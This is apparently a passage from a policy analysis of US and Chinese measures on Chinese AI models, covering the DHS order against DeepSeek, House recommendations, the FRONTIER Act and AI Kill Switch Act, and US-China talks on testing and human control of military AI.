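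The assessment of Kimi K3, which Just Security cites as evidence that reviewing Chinese models is feasible, shows only that testing them is feasible. A review before release also needs the developer to hand over the model and wait. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3, for example, came out weeks after Z.ai had launched the model. By then, software companies could learn from a bad result what kinds of attack to expect, and a hosting site could remove the model in response, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

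Testing after release also works less well for closed Chinese models. CAISI could buy access to one as an ordinary customer, but it couldn't alter the weights or be sure that other customers were getting the same model. If Beijing's proposed export controls led more developers to keep their weights in China, foreign criminals would have fewer models to download, but American testers would know less about the models kept there.

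### The order against DeepSeek

The firmest American restriction on a Chinese model so far applies to government purchases. On 24 July, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. He used a 2018 law on the security of the government's technology supplies. The order became public only on 19 October, as MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* explains. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.)

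The order also covers products other companies built with DeepSeek's technology, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, which come under separate authorities. Agencies can request exceptions, for instance if removal would interrupt a critical function, and the secretary must review the order every year (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026)). Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and consumers can still use DeepSeek.

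Mullin's reasons have little to do with the dangers that the August review tests for. He mainly worried that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government can demand it, and that its phone app contains security flaws. Those problems affect people who use DeepSeek's own service, whereas an agency that ran the weights on its own servers wouldn't send its questions to China. Mullin also warned, however, that the models might contain malware. The order doesn't cover models from Z.ai or Moonshot, even though Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than the DeepSeek model that Anthropic tested. The order therefore protects government data without reducing the misuse of Chinese models.

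### The House committees' recommendations

The House report makes 12 recommendations in five groups. It wants to build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. Yeni Şafak reports the main restrictions:

- Federal agencies and companies working on federal contracts would stop using Chinese models from any developer.
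- Operators of critical infrastructure would remove them from sensitive functions.
- Organisations could not spend federal cybersecurity grants on them.

These restrictions would extend the DeepSeek order's approach to more models and users. They would protect power companies and hospitals if Chinese models turned out to contain hidden flaws. They would not apply to most private businesses or require any model to be safety-tested before release.

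The committees also want a national programme for American open-weight models. Mint says it would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Uren thinks this is the report's best idea, because companies will keep turning to Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers of American open-weight models from some legal risks.

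An American alternative could attract many of the businesses that choose Qwen or Kimi for their price and flexibility. It would do less to prevent misuse, because criminals could download the American model too and remove its safeguards, and the August framework would exempt it from review just as it exempts GLM-5.3. The programme would make AI safer mainly if the government tested the models before publishing them. Since public money would pay for much of the computing, the government could make testing a condition of support without passing a law that binds the whole industry.

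### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to a general safety rule is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with colleagues from both parties on 23 July. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, its main provisions would require frontier developers to disclose certain details of their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents to the government, and let independent reviewers check their work.

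The government would license competing organisations to carry out that review and could revoke the licence of any that did it poorly, according to a press release from Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the duties depend on a developer's size, and Saxena says they depend on what a system can do. Neither account mentions an exemption for open-weight models or a rule for foreign companies. If the bill's text matches these accounts, it could cover Nvidia's open models, which would close part of the gap in the August framework. A large Chinese developer might also meet the definition, but a regulator would have the same difficulty as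 the states in making it comply.

The AI Kill Switch Act is one of two other bills with narrower aims. It would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). OpenAI could shut down a closed model by switching off its service, but no developer can shut down a model whose weights people have already downloaded. If the bill covered open-weight models, it would in effect forbid publishing them.

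The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Act would not review models for safety, so a Chinese developer could comply by copying nothing and still publish a model that builds exploits. The sanctions might delay such a model if copying contributes as much to Chinese progress as American companies claim.

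Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its new members take their seats in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are comfortable for passing a bill but too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

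### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No American rule can make a Chinese developer test a model before publishing it, but the Chinese government could. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' written statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

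Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York that month. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, relaying The Hindu, gives the same account. The exchange would be useful if it helped Chinese officials add tests for hacking and biology to their existing assessments, but exchanging methods doesn't oblige either country to use them.

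Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither report mentions an agreement on testing models or publishing weights.

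The public record shows that the two governments created a dialogue and promised an incident channel, but not whether anyone has used the channel or whether experts have compared their tests. Just Security expresses hope for a neutral international agency whose assessments both countries would accept. That is unlikely for now, because Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

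A narrower agreement may be more realistic. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that share child sexual abuse material. He thinks cooperation on AI can last if the common interest is clear, narrow and technical. Keeping highly capable hacking models away from criminals might qualify. China named attacks by non-state groups as a danger when it proposed its export controls in October, and those controls would give it legal power to block the export of such a model.

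Each government could check much of an agreement like this for itself. When a Chinese developer published a new model's weights, CAISI could download them and measure whether the model exceeded the agreed limit. Chinese testers could do the same with a model from Nvidia. If either country broke the agreement, the other would find out, but too late to stop the release. Models that stay on a developer's own servers are much harder to verify because checking them would require inspectors inside the laboratories. Even METR could examine OpenAI's records only on OpenAI's terms.
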